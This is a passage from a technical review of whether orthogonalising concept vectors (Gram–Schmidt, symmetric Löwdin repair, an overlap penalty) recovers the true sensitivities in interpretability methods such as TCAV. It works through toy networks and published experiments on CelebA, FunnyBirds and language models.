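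A small change is not necessarily correct, though. *Centrality of Lowdin orthogonalizations* (2011) gives the general solution for orthogonal vectors as V G^(−1/2) multiplied by any rotation or reflection. There are therefore infinitely many candidates, and orthogonality does not favour any of them. Neither orthogonality nor the small size of the change explains why the symmetric method gave the right answer here.

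### Conditions for an exact repair

The repair is exact for any number of concepts if each concept is present in half of the examples and the true encoding directions are orthogonal and of length one. If P is the matrix of these directions and R is the correlation matrix of the labels, the difference-of-means vectors are V = PR. Then G = VᵀV = R², so G^(−1/2) is the inverse of R, and V G^(−1/2) = P. This works because v₁ contains as much of p₂ as v₂ contains of p₁, and the method divides the overlap equally.

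The argument therefore assumes that the encoding directions are orthogonal and equally long, and that the labels have equal variance. In the next table, the directions stay orthogonal while the other two assumptions are relaxed one at a time. Each sensitivity is for concept 1, along a unit vector, and its true value is 0.

| Change to the example | Estimated v₁ and v₂ | Before repair | After symmetric repair |
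|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Concept 2 encoded twice as strongly | (1, 1), (0.5, 2) | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Concept 2 encoded half as strongly | (1, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Concept 2 present in only 10% of examples | (1, 0.12), (0.33, 1) | 0.12 | −0.11 |

In the last row, 80 percent of the examples with concept 2, the rare concept, also have concept 1, the common one. The rare concept's vector therefore contains a lot of the common concept, while the common concept's vector contains little of the rare one. Dividing the overlap equally overcorrects the common concept, so the false effect changes sign but stays about as large.

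When label variances are unequal, multiplying each difference-of-means vector by the variance of its label (0.25 for a concept present in half of the examples, 0.09 for one present in a tenth) makes the mixing symmetric again. The analyst can't make a similar correction for unequal strengths of encoding, because it would require knowing the lengths of the true directions.

Scaling concept vectors to length one, a common practice, can introduce an error into the repair. With two concepts, the estimated vectors already have the same length, so scaling makes no difference. But suppose that concept 1 has a label correlation of 0.5 with each of two other concepts, which are uncorrelated with each other. Its estimated vector is then longer than theirs, and scaling all three before the symmetric repair leaves concept 1 about 2 degrees off. This small error can still change a TCAV score, because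 the score counts only signs, and a slight rotation can flip the sign of a derivative close to zero.

Both procedures also produce only linear combinations of the original vectors. If an airplane vector partly encodes sky and the analyst has no sky vector, orthogonalising the airplane vector against the car and ship vectors will generally not remove the sky component.

### The same vectors from a different network

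A second network encodes concept 1 along (1, 0.5) and concept 2 along (0.5, 1), and its output weights are again (0, 1). The labels in the probe dataset are uncorrelated, so the difference-of-means vectors equal the encoding directions. These are the same vectors as before, with the same cosine similarity of 0.8, but this time they need no correction. Adding concept 1 to an image does raise the output by 0.5, because the network encodes concept 1 partly along the second axis, the only one with a nonzero output weight.

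The symmetric method again moves v₁ to (1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of 0 when the true value is 0.5. Any other procedure that moves v₁ to (1, 0) gives the same wrong answer. Gram–Schmidt with v₂ kept fixed gives −0.3, as before.

These two networks belong to a continuous family. For any assumed label correlation below 1, some pair of encoding directions would produce the observed vectors:

| Label correlation | Encoding direction of concept 1 | Encoding direction of concept 2 | Cosine similarity of the two | True sensitivity to concept 1 |
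|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | (0.93, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.93) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (1.67, −0.83) | (−0.83, 1.67) | −0.80 | −0.83 |

The symmetric method gives the right direction in the third row. Gram–Schmidt with v₂ kept gives the right direction for concept 1 in the last row, where the network encodes the two concepts along nearly opposing directions. Any procedure that uses only the vectors and the output weights must return the same answer in all four rows, so it can be right in at most one.

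Orthogonalisation doesn't use the label correlations, R. An analyst who knows R can solve V = PR for P without assuming anything about angles, as joint regression on all the labels does. Many TCAV users don't know R because they collect a separate set of images for each concept and label them only for that concept.

### Do networks encode correlated concepts at right angles?

A layer with *m* neurons has room for at most *m* exactly orthogonal directions. For this reason, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025), which trains concept vectors with a penalty on overlap, assumes far more neurons than concepts. The limit is rarely a problem for the concepts an analyst names, but the network may need to encode many more than that. Researchers call it superposition when a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, which is possible here.

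A layer can hold many more directions if they need only be nearly orthogonal. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, if only a few features are active in any one input. ("Feature" is the usual word for anything a network encodes, whether or not it has a human name.) By their formula for random directions, about 6,400 neurons are enough for a million directions with pairwise cosine similarities all between −0.1 and 0.1.

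But a network doesn't have to use nearly orthogonal directions. The next layer can read a concept out of the activations with a readout vector that differs from the concept's encoding direction. In the second network, the readout (4/3, −2/3) has a dot product of 1 with the encoding direction of concept 1 and 0 with that of concept 2, so it recovers concept 1 perfectly even though the encoding directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". The readout for one feature has to be nearly orthogonal to the encoding directions of the others. They construct cases in which all the encoding directions are almost parallel and linear readouts still work.

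They also prove that different features must have nearly orthogonal directions if all the encoding directions and readouts have lengths close to 1 and recovery is accurate for every sparse combination of features, including combinations that never occur in the data. A network trained on correlated features doesn't have to meet that accuracy requirement, so we can't conclude from the proof that keeping its weights small would make its concepts nearly orthogonal.

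In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, small networks that compress a list of features into a shorter code and then reconstruct the list. In one experiment, 12 features had correlations arranged in a ring, so that each was most strongly correlated with its neighbours. When the code had fewer than six numbers, the network encoded the features around a circle, with correlated ones close together. When the code had 12 numbers, the network gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

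They found similar arrangements in autoencoders that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December". This overlap helps the network reconstruct "Christmas", because the presence of "December" is evidence for it. Clusters of related words were distinct when the autoencoder compressed each passage's record to 200 numbers and weaker when it used 800, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. So keeping weights small can favour overlapping directions when features are correlated. Correlated features sometimes merge into one, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had observed earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and no choice of vectors can separate concepts that a layer has merged.

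These are small networks trained to reproduce their input, and an image classifier may behave differently. Even so, the results suggest that orthogonal encoding is least safe to assume for correlated concepts, which are the ones analysts want to orthogonalise. If the probe dataset resembles the training data, both causes of overlap will be present. Suppose that the encoding directions have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.5, placed symmetrically between the axes, and that the labels also have a correlation of 0.5. The true sensitivity to concept 1 is 0.26. The estimated vector, scaled to length one, overstates it as 0.56, while the symmetric repair removes it entirely, giving 0.

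### Stretching a neuron

Angles in activation space have a more basic problem. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we double the neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, its activation doubles on every input, but the next layer receives exactly what it did before, so the network computes the same function.

This change does not preserve the angles between concept vectors. If a network encodes two concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the directions are orthogonal. Doubling the second neuron's activation changes them to (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

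Rescaling a neuron leaves the true sensitivity unchanged, because the encoding direction scales with the activations and the output weights scale inversely. In the original example, doubling the second neuron's activation gives p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (0, 2) and w = (0, 0.5), so the true sensitivities are still 0 and 1. The estimated vector for concept 1 becomes (1, 1), and its false sensitivity is still 0.5. But the symmetric repair, which was exact before, now returns (0.99, 0.16), with a sensitivity of 0.08. The repaired explanation has changed although the network's behaviour has not. Since the causal concept effect depends only on that behaviour, a method based on angles can match it in general only by luck or with a further assumption.

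Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general principle that if a quantity changes when someone rewrites a network's weights without changing its function, it is a property of those particular weights and not of the function. They distinguish displacements, such as difference-of-means vectors, from readouts, such as the weights of a linear classifier. When the activations change from a to Aa for some invertible matrix A, displacements are multiplied by A and readouts by the inverse of its transpose. The inner product of a readout and a displacement stays the same, but cosine similarities generally change.

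This also affects the choice of concept vector in ordinary TCAV. The gradient is a readout, so its product with a difference-of-means vector stays the same when neurons are rescaled, and the sign stays the same even if the vector is then scaled to length one. Classifier weights are also readouts, so their product with the gradient can change, including its sign. For example, if the weights are (1, −1) and the gradient is (1, 0.5), the sensitivity is 0.5. Doubling the first neuron's activation changes the gradient to (0.5, 0.5) and the weights of a classifier with the same boundary to (0.5, −1), so the sensitivity becomes −0.25.

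How freely vectors can be transformed without changing the network's output depends on where in the network they are. Yao and colleagues give the example of attention in a language model, which compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot products. In the standard design, a compensating transformation of the queries can cancel any invertible transformation of the keys, so angles among keys mean little. These transformations don't change the residual stream, the vector of activations to which each layer adds its result, so they give no reason to distrust angles there.

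One can object that an analyst is explaining a single trained network, whose weights and angles are fixed. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who draws a more general conclusion from those angles should first show that they are stable across training runs. Training could well favour some sets of weights over others, for instance by penalising large ones, and this might make the angles reproducible, but it wouldn't make an orthogonalised vector equal to the encoding direction.

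### Choosing another inner product

If the ordinary dot product is an arbitrary way to measure angles, a different inner product might make orthogonalisation work. An inner product is any rule of the form aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. For any linearly independent encoding directions, some M makes them orthogonal and equally long. With that M, the symmetric repair is exact as long as the labels have equal variances. But the two example networks require different choices of M, so someone has to find the right one for each network.

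*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a way of finding it for the last step of a language model. In that step, the probability of each possible next word is proportional to exp(λ · γ), where λ is a vector for the text so far and γ is a vector for the word. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with the inverse transpose of A times λ leaves every probability unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine the angles between word vectors.

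They suggest choosing an inner product in which "causally separable" concepts are orthogonal, meaning concepts that can vary freely and in isolation. Language and gender are an example, since all four combinations exist: king, queen, roi and reine. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot make both changes at once. To calculate this causal inner product, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. A randomly drawn word being French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

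⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The assumption doesn't settle the formula completely. As many free numbers remain as the vectors have dimensions, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. The formula is equivalent to whitening, which transforms the word vectors so that they have equal variance in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

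They tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but related ones, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages, often were not. They also used the inner product to convert word directions into directions for changing the text vector. Moving the text vector along the male-to-female direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king". This is better evidence for the construction than the angles are, because it shows effects on the model's output.

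Park and colleagues leave the activations of intermediate layers, where concept vectors normally live, to future work. The natural adaptation would be to whiten with the covariance of the activations on the probe dataset. In the two example networks, without noise, this gives the following sensitivities to concept 1, along vectors of length one:

| Vector for concept 1 | Correlated labels, orthogonal encoding | Uncorrelated labels, overlapping encoding |
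|---|---|---|
| True encoding direction | 0 | 0.45 |
| Estimated vector | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gram–Schmidt, v₂ kept | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Symmetric repair | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric repair after whitening | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Whitening corrects the error in the network with overlapping directions, but it brings back more than half of the error in the network with correlated labels. The covariance of the activations includes the correlation between the concepts, so whitening builds that correlation into the new inner product as if it were part of the geometry. Park and colleagues avoid this by drawing words uniformly from the vocabulary, and they warn in a footnote that words drawn from real text could introduce such correlations. A hidden layer has no vocabulary to draw from, so the analyst would need a dataset in which the concepts are uncorrelated, and on such a dataset the difference of means needs no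 correction.

Others doubt that the near-orthogonality in language models means much. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis of a follow-up study that found orthogonal relations between categories such as "animal" and "mammal" in Gemma-2B. They found the same relations for joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories, including one with words like toaster, penguin and submarine, also showed these relations, as did untrained word vectors.

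They point out that if a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the words meant. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, but random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in *n* dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. A similarity of 0.02 is therefore typical of unrelated directions.

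The example of joy and sadness is disputable because a text can express both or neither, which would make them separable in Park and colleagues' sense. The results for nonsense categories and untrained vectors are harder to dismiss. They show that small similarities after whitening are weak evidence of having found the right inner product. They don't show that the causal inner product is wrong, and random vectors would not produce the non-zero similarities between related concepts in LLaMA-2. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats near-zero values of the causal inner product as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, an interpretation that needs a comparison with random directions.

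### What the activations reveal without labels

The analyst gets the same concept vectors from both example networks, but the networks' activations differ. In the network with correlated labels, the activations lie at the corners of a square, and the corners for "both concepts" and "neither" each hold 37.5 percent of the examples. In the network with overlapping directions, the activations lie at the corners of a slanted parallelogram, and each corner holds 25 percent. Someone with access to the activations might therefore recover the encoding directions even without labels.

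Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, work out when this is possible. They assume that each activation vector is Dz, where z lists how strongly each concept is present and D is an invertible matrix. A method identifies the concepts if it is guaranteed to recover every entry of z, apart from their order and scale. They prove guarantees for four methods:

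| Method | Condition on the concepts | Condition on the encoding | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Orthogonal directions of length one | None |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one normally distributed | Any independent directions | None |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis | Any distribution | Any independent directions | Each concept changes different pixels |
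| Independent mechanism analysis | Any distribution | Any independent directions | Concepts change the image in orthogonal ways, with relative strengths that vary between images |

PCA is the method closest to orthogonalisation, because it finds orthogonal directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. It is guaranteed to recover the concepts only if they are encoded orthogonally, are uncorrelated and have unequal variances. If the variances were equal, the result could be rotated and its components would still be uncorrelated. Each of the two example networks violates one of the first two conditions, and PCA returns the same wrong directions for both, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Leemann and colleagues consider orthogonal encoding "rather unlikely in practice". ICA doesn't require it and would recover the right directions in the network where they overlap, but it requires the concepts to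 be independent.

The last two methods allow correlated concepts because they also use the images, examining how each candidate concept's value responds to small changes in each pixel. If a bird's wings and head occupy different parts of every picture, the right concepts respond to different pixels, even if certain wings usually appear with certain heads. Both methods assume a form of orthogonality in how concepts alter images, but they don't restrict the angles between concept vectors. Both proofs also assume that the network ignores any change to the image that none of the concepts could cause. Independent mechanism analysis needs varying strengths because more than one set of concepts can satisfy the orthogonality condition. Leemann and colleagues give the example of the sky, which could be divided into left and right halves just as well as into upper and lower halves.

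*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reaches a related result for language models in which each text activates only a few features. If the data include every combination of features, any other equally efficient way of describing the activations must use at least twice as many features for some text. The Elements images in which red and triangle always occurred together lack this variety of combinations.

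Leemann and colleagues tested the four methods on pictures of simple 3D shapes with six varying properties. They made two of the properties correlated and scored the discovered concepts from 0 to 1 by how well each matched exactly one true property. In all 12 combinations of four kinds of autoencoder and three correlated pairs, PCA scored 5 to 75 percent lower than the network's own neurons. Disjoint mechanism analysis scored highest in 11 of the 12. The comparison puts PCA at a slight disadvantage, because these autoencoders were designed to give each property its own neuron, and any rotation tends to undo that.

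A classifier with six neurons in the layer they examined, trained on the same kind of pictures, is closer to the networks that TCAV explains. A smaller spread means a stronger correlation between floor and background colour:

| Method | No correlation | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.15 | Spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
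| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

ICA lost about half of its score once the two colours were correlated, as the theory would suggest. Disjoint mechanism analysis did best under correlation, but its highest score was only 0.44, and without correlation it scored well below ICA. Its guarantee holds for ideal encoders, and this classifier evidently wasn't close to one. The class labels depended on only some of the properties, so training did little to make the network encode the others in a recoverable way.

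## What happens when concept vectors are orthogonalised in trained networks?

An analyst working with a trained network rarely knows the encoding directions, so they usually cannot check in advance whether those directions are orthogonal. They can still orthogonalise the concept vectors and test how well they work. Erogullari and colleagues did this with two image classifiers and a generative model. They added a penalty on overlap to the procedure that estimates the vectors, rather than applying a formula such as Gram–Schmidt to finished vectors.

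### A penalty on overlap

The method starts from difference-of-means vectors, written as the solution of a regression. For each concept, the regression finds the vector w and the constant b that best predict the activations a from the concept's label t, which is 1 or −1. Its loss is the sum of squared errors over all examples:

L_fit = Σ ‖a − t w − b‖²

Erogullari and colleagues fit all the concepts together and add a second term:

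L = L_fit + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors. If they have length one, CCᵀ is the table of their cosine similarities, which equals the identity matrix I when all the vectors are orthogonal. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. A pair of vectors with similarity s appears twice in the table, so it adds 2s² to the penalty, which is 1.28 for a similarity of 0.8 but only 0.02 for a similarity of 0.1. The penalty therefore acts mostly on the vectors that overlap most.

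α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is zero, the result is the ordinary difference of means. Erogullari and colleagues warn that a very large α will probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer represent the concepts.

A second version of the loss lets the analyst choose which pairs to separate. It multiplies the table entries of the chosen pairs by a number β before squaring. A β above 1 pushes those pairs apart more strongly, and a β below 1 lets them keep some overlap. Because β is squared too, a β of 100 makes the penalty on a chosen pair 10,000 times as large.

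Rearranging the fitting term shows what this loss can and cannot do. Once b has its best value, the term for one concept equals a constant plus

N · Var(t) · ‖w − v‖²

where N is the number of examples and v is the ordinary difference-of-means solution. The complete loss is therefore smallest for vectors that are nearly orthogonal and still close to the original ones. Symmetric orthogonalisation has almost the same aim. For two vectors of equal length whose concepts are equally common, the two methods give the same directions, provided that α is large enough to remove the overlap and the optimiser finds the minimum.

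Each fitting term in the loss uses the labels of only one concept, so the loss does not include the correlation between the labels of different concepts. The two example networks in the previous section, which have the same difference-of-means vectors, would therefore get the same repaired vectors, although only one needs repair. The datasets in these experiments have labels for every concept on every image, so the correlations could have been calculated.

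### Faces and birds

The main dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling", "bald" and "wearing necktie". Erogullari and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, to recognise blond hair, and computed a vector for each attribute at the last convolutional layer.

The original vectors overlapped in a pattern that followed the labels. Vectors for attributes common among the women in the photographs were similar to one another, as were those for attributes common among the men, and similarities between the two groups were negative. The vectors for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" were very similar, while those for "moustache" and "heavy makeup" pointed in roughly opposite directions.

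The second dataset contained 50 classes of cartoon birds, assembled from parts by the FunnyBirds program, with beak and tail types deliberately correlated. Birds with the first type of beak had the first type of tail in 70 percent of cases and each of the two other tails in 15 percent. The other beaks followed the same pattern, each with its own most common tail. If the four beaks are equally common, the linear model predicts that the difference-of-means vector for the first beak contains 0.55 times the direction of the first tail.

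Erogullari and colleagues started from the ordinary vectors and ran the optimisation for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, with α at 0.01 or 0.1. They measured a concept's orthogonality as 1 minus its average absolute cosine similarity with all the other concepts. Average orthogonality rose to 1 or very close to it in all four combinations of network and dataset. This measure can miss a single large overlap, since a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to one of 39 others and 0 to the rest would still score 0.98. But the full table of similarities for CelebA also came to resemble the identity matrix, so the optimisation did remove the large overlaps.

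The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measured how well the vectors still represented their concepts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept has a larger dot product with the vector than a randomly chosen image without it. A vector no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In most runs the average AUROC rose at first, then fell gradually and settled slightly below its starting value.

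Concepts varied widely around the average. For VGG16 on CelebA, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most, while "black hair" hardly changed, although its vector also became more orthogonal to the others. Some concepts gained and others lost in both the female-associated and male-associated blocks. "Young" probably lost because people judge age from features that are themselves attributes, including grey hair, a receding hairline and bags under the eyes, and a vector with no component along any of these has lost much of the evidence for youth.

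Complete orthogonality is a doubtful goal for some of these concepts. CelebA includes both "goatee" and "no beard", for example. Adding a goatee to a face necessarily changes whether it has a beard, so a goatee vector that is orthogonal to the "no beard" vector leaves out part of the concept.

Each bird has exactly one of four beak types. If the types are equally common, their difference-of-means vectors add up to zero and so span at most three dimensions, too few for four orthogonal vectors. An optimiser that makes all four orthogonal therefore has to add something to them that does not come from the differences between beaks.

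### How strong should the penalty be?

Erogullari and colleagues also varied α by factors of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, using VGG16 and CelebA. In this experiment, they started from random vectors and trained for 500 epochs. Orthogonality increased with α until it was complete. AUROC was slightly higher with a small penalty than with none, and dropped sharply when α was large. For α between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors were fully orthogonal and AUROC was higher than without the penalty.

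They describe this as a trade-off between orthogonality and separating examples correctly, but the vectors were already fully orthogonal at an α of 1, so greater orthogonality is unlikely to explain the drop at larger values. The random start is a more likely cause. With a huge penalty, the optimiser quickly reaches some orthogonal set of vectors, whatever they represent, and the fitting term is then too weak to rotate the set towards the concepts. Starting from the difference-of-means vectors may avoid this collapse.

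The best range probably doesn't transfer to other networks either. The fitting term is measured in squared activations, so it depends on the scale of a layer's activations, whereas cosine similarities do not.

### What AUROC rewards

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for "directional correctness", meaning that a vector points the right way for its concept. They suggest stopping the optimisation once AUROC has fallen by more than a chosen amount. But AUROC measures how well a vector detects its concept, and Pahde and colleagues had already shown that classifier weights can detect a concept well without pointing along the direction that encodes it.

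The two example networks show how misleading the proxy can be. With random noise added to both neurons (a standard deviation of 0.5), the AUROC for concept 1 is as follows:

| Network | Estimated vector | Orthogonalised vector | What the repair did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated labels, orthogonal encoding | 0.93 | 0.92 | Corrected the direction |
| Uncorrelated labels, overlapping encoding | 0.88 | 0.90 | Spoiled a correct direction |

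In the network with correlated labels, the repair is right but AUROC falls, because concept 2 is evidence for concept 1 and a vector that contains some of concept 2 is a better detector. In the other network, the repair is wrong but AUROC rises, because concept 2 carries no information about concept 1 and only adds variation to the dot products, so a vector less affected by it separates the examples better. The early rise in AUROC on CelebA and FunnyBirds may have a similar cause. Erogullari and colleagues attribute it to optimising all the vectors jointly. Their explanation is compatible with this one, but it doesn't show that the directions improved.

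Experiments with real photographs also show that detection accuracy reveals little about a vector. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 everyday objects on the activations of ResNet50, another image network. For each object, such as a horse, they then collected pictures without a horse that the classifier had labelled as horse pictures. They used these mistakes as the positive examples for a second classifier, whose training pictures contained no horses. Across the 148 objects, these second classifiers were still 74 percent accurate on new pictures, compared with 81 percent for the originals. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for an object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

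Some similarity was inevitable because the first classifier had selected the examples for the second. Even so, a classifier could get most of the accuracy above chance from things that only appear alongside the object. An orthogonalised vector could likewise keep a fairly good AUROC after losing much of its concept.

Adding orthogonality as a second criterion does not solve the problem. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of computing concept vectors on datasets including CelebA. In DINOv2, a large image network, each concept's highest cosine similarity with any other concept averaged 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.17 for the weights of a linear support vector machine, which had no orthogonality penalty. The support vector machine also had the higher AUROC, 0.88 against 0.83. Ordinary classifier weights would therefore already look like a successful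 repair by the two measures that Erogullari and colleagues used. But Pahde and colleagues found that such weights lie further from the true change in activations.

Two vectors with a similarity of 0.82 are about 35 degrees apart, so orthogonalising them turns each by about 28 degrees if they share the correction equally. This rotation is a large error if the original vector was accurate, but it could be an equally large improvement if it was not.

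### Heatmaps and neckties

Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors, which gives evidence that does not depend on AUROC. They first drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traced the dot product of an image's activations and a concept vector back to the pixels that contributed to it.

With the original vectors, the heatmap for "blond hair" showed negative relevance on the necktie, and vice versa. After orthogonalisation, each heatmap still highlighted the right region, and much of the negative relevance was gone.

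The paper interprets the original heatmaps as a sign that the model uses one concept as evidence against the other, but they are better evidence about the vectors. The analyst constructs the dot product with a necktie vector, and the network may not use it to compute its output for "blond hair". The cleaner heatmaps do show that the new vectors are less entangled, meaning that each responds less to the other concept. But where a network encodes two concepts in overlapping directions, the correct direction for one will have a non-zero dot product with the other. A heatmap with no trace of the second concept would then suggest that the vector had moved away from the encoding direction.

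The second application comes closer to testing the direction itself. A diffusion autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a code and reconstructs the picture from it by removing noise step by step. Erogullari and colleagues used one trained on CelebA and moved a face's code by various distances along either the original or the orthogonalised "necktie" vector. Both vectors added a necktie to the reconstructed picture, but the original also added a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonalised one left the face largely unchanged.

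This is what one would expect if the orthogonalised vector were closer to the encoding direction of "necktie". It is the paper's best evidence that orthogonalisation can improve a direction, but it consists of only a handful of example pictures, with no count of how often a moustache appeared. A fair count would compare the two vectors at step sizes that make the necktie equally visible, because a smaller step adds less of every concept. The result also concerns the latent code of a generative model, which may arrange concepts differently from the layers of a classifier.

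### The planted timestamp

The only use tested quantitatively was removing a shortcut. Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40 percent of CelebA photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others. They also pasted a white box of varying size at a random position in half the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. VGG16, trained on these pictures to recognise blond hair, learned to rely on the timestamp, and its accuracy was poor on an "attacked" test set in which every picture had one.

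To correct the network without retraining it, they used P-ClArC, a method that subtracts the part of the activations along a concept vector while the network is running. They compared the ordinary timestamp vector with one that they had orthogonalised for 500 epochs, with α at 1 and β at 100:

| Vector removed | Attacked pictures | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Poor accuracy | Good accuracy |
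| Ordinary timestamp vector | Slightly better | Large drop |
| Orthogonalised timestamp vector | Good accuracy | Good accuracy |

Heatmaps were consistent with this. The ordinary vector's heatmap highlighted both the box and the timestamp, while the orthogonalised vector's had a larger share of its relevance on the timestamp.

Blond hair probably contributed more to the damage on clean pictures than the white box, which was added to create entanglement. The ordinary timestamp vector contains every concept in proportion to how much more common it is in pictures with a timestamp than in those without. The box appears in 50 percent of pictures with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without, a difference of 0.4. If 15 percent of the people are blond, blond hair appears in 93 percent of pictures with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without, a difference of 0.84. This difference stays above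 0.75 for any share of blond people between 10 and 30 percent. Subtracting the timestamp vector therefore removes much of the evidence for blond hair, which the network is supposed to recognise.

Other work on the same kind of correction points to this mechanism. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that if a shortcut's labels are correlated with those of the relevant concepts, the shortcut's difference-of-means vector points along a mixture of both. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) measured high similarities between shortcut vectors and class directions in a network trained on FunnyBirds, and gives this as the reason such corrections reduced the network's accuracy.

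Orthogonalisation evidently separated the timestamp from blond hair well enough for the correction to work. This success was not trivial, because the network had learned to use both as evidence for the same answer. It could have encoded them in overlapping directions, and orthogonalising them would then have removed part of the timestamp's own direction.

In other respects the test was easy. Printed digits, a white rectangle and hair colour look nothing alike and mostly occupy different parts of the picture, so a convolutional network can easily detect them with different neurons. That favours orthogonal encoding, the condition under which the repair is most likely to be right. A harder test would plant a shortcut using concepts that share pixels and partly share a meaning, such as "lipstick" and "heavy makeup", or "smiling" and "high cheekbones".

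### The missing comparison with known sensitivities

These experiments show that orthogonalised vectors can detect concepts well and be useful for editing. None of them computes a TCAV score or compares a sensitivity with a known effect, so they leave open whether the vectors recover how strongly a network's output depends on each concept.

The materials for such a test already existed. Printing a timestamp on a photograph produces a pair of images, with and without the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the orthogonality loss, had used such pairs to check ordinary concept vectors. With FunnyBirds, an experimenter could redraw a bird with a different beak and the same tail, measure the true effect of the beak on the output, and compare it with the sensitivity along the beak vector before and after orthogonalisation.

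Later work has used the idea mostly for other purposes. *OrtSAE* applies a similar penalty to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without using labels. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) makes the vectors for traits such as "power" and "coordination" orthogonal so that a user can adjust several traits of a language model at once. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite the orthogonality loss but do not include it among their 16 methods. Rane and colleagues list forced orthogonality among the fixes that treat one symptom but not the cause, which they think is the habit of analysing each concept separately. They compared their own method with seven others in simulations where the true importance of each concept was known. The seven included both ordinary kinds of concept vector but not orthogonalised ones, so they argued their criticism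 of orthogonalisation without testing it there.

*Hide and Seek*, a study by Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a direct test. They trained three image networks on CelebA to predict whether a face was male and whether it was attractive, and took 26 other attributes as concepts. They measured each attribute's true importance by blacking out the part of the face that showed it and averaging the change in predicted probability over 100 pictures. They then ranked all 52 pairs of attribute and class by this measure and by TCAV score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.32 for ResNet18 and about 0.2 for the other two networks. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, it was between 0.03 and 0.12.

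These low figures cannot all be due to overlapping vectors, because a score that counts only signs is a poor basis for ranking concepts by strength. The reference is also flawed, because blacking out a mouth to hide a smile hides any lipstick too.

Tokas and colleagues use symmetric orthogonalisation in their own method, but to locate concepts in images. They take concept vectors from a model that places text and images in a common space, make them orthogonal, and use them to find the patches of a picture that show each concept. They then score the concept's importance by hiding those patches and running the network again, so the score's accuracy provides little evidence about sensitivities along orthogonalised vectors. They add that orthogonalisation may be unnecessary or may even introduce noise, depending on the model that supplies the vectors. An experimenter could still use their 52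 pairs to test it by orthogonalising the TCAV vectors, recomputing the sensitivities with their sizes as well as their signs, and checking whether the agreement with the measured effects improves.

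## Can conditioning on co-occurring concepts recover the true sensitivity?

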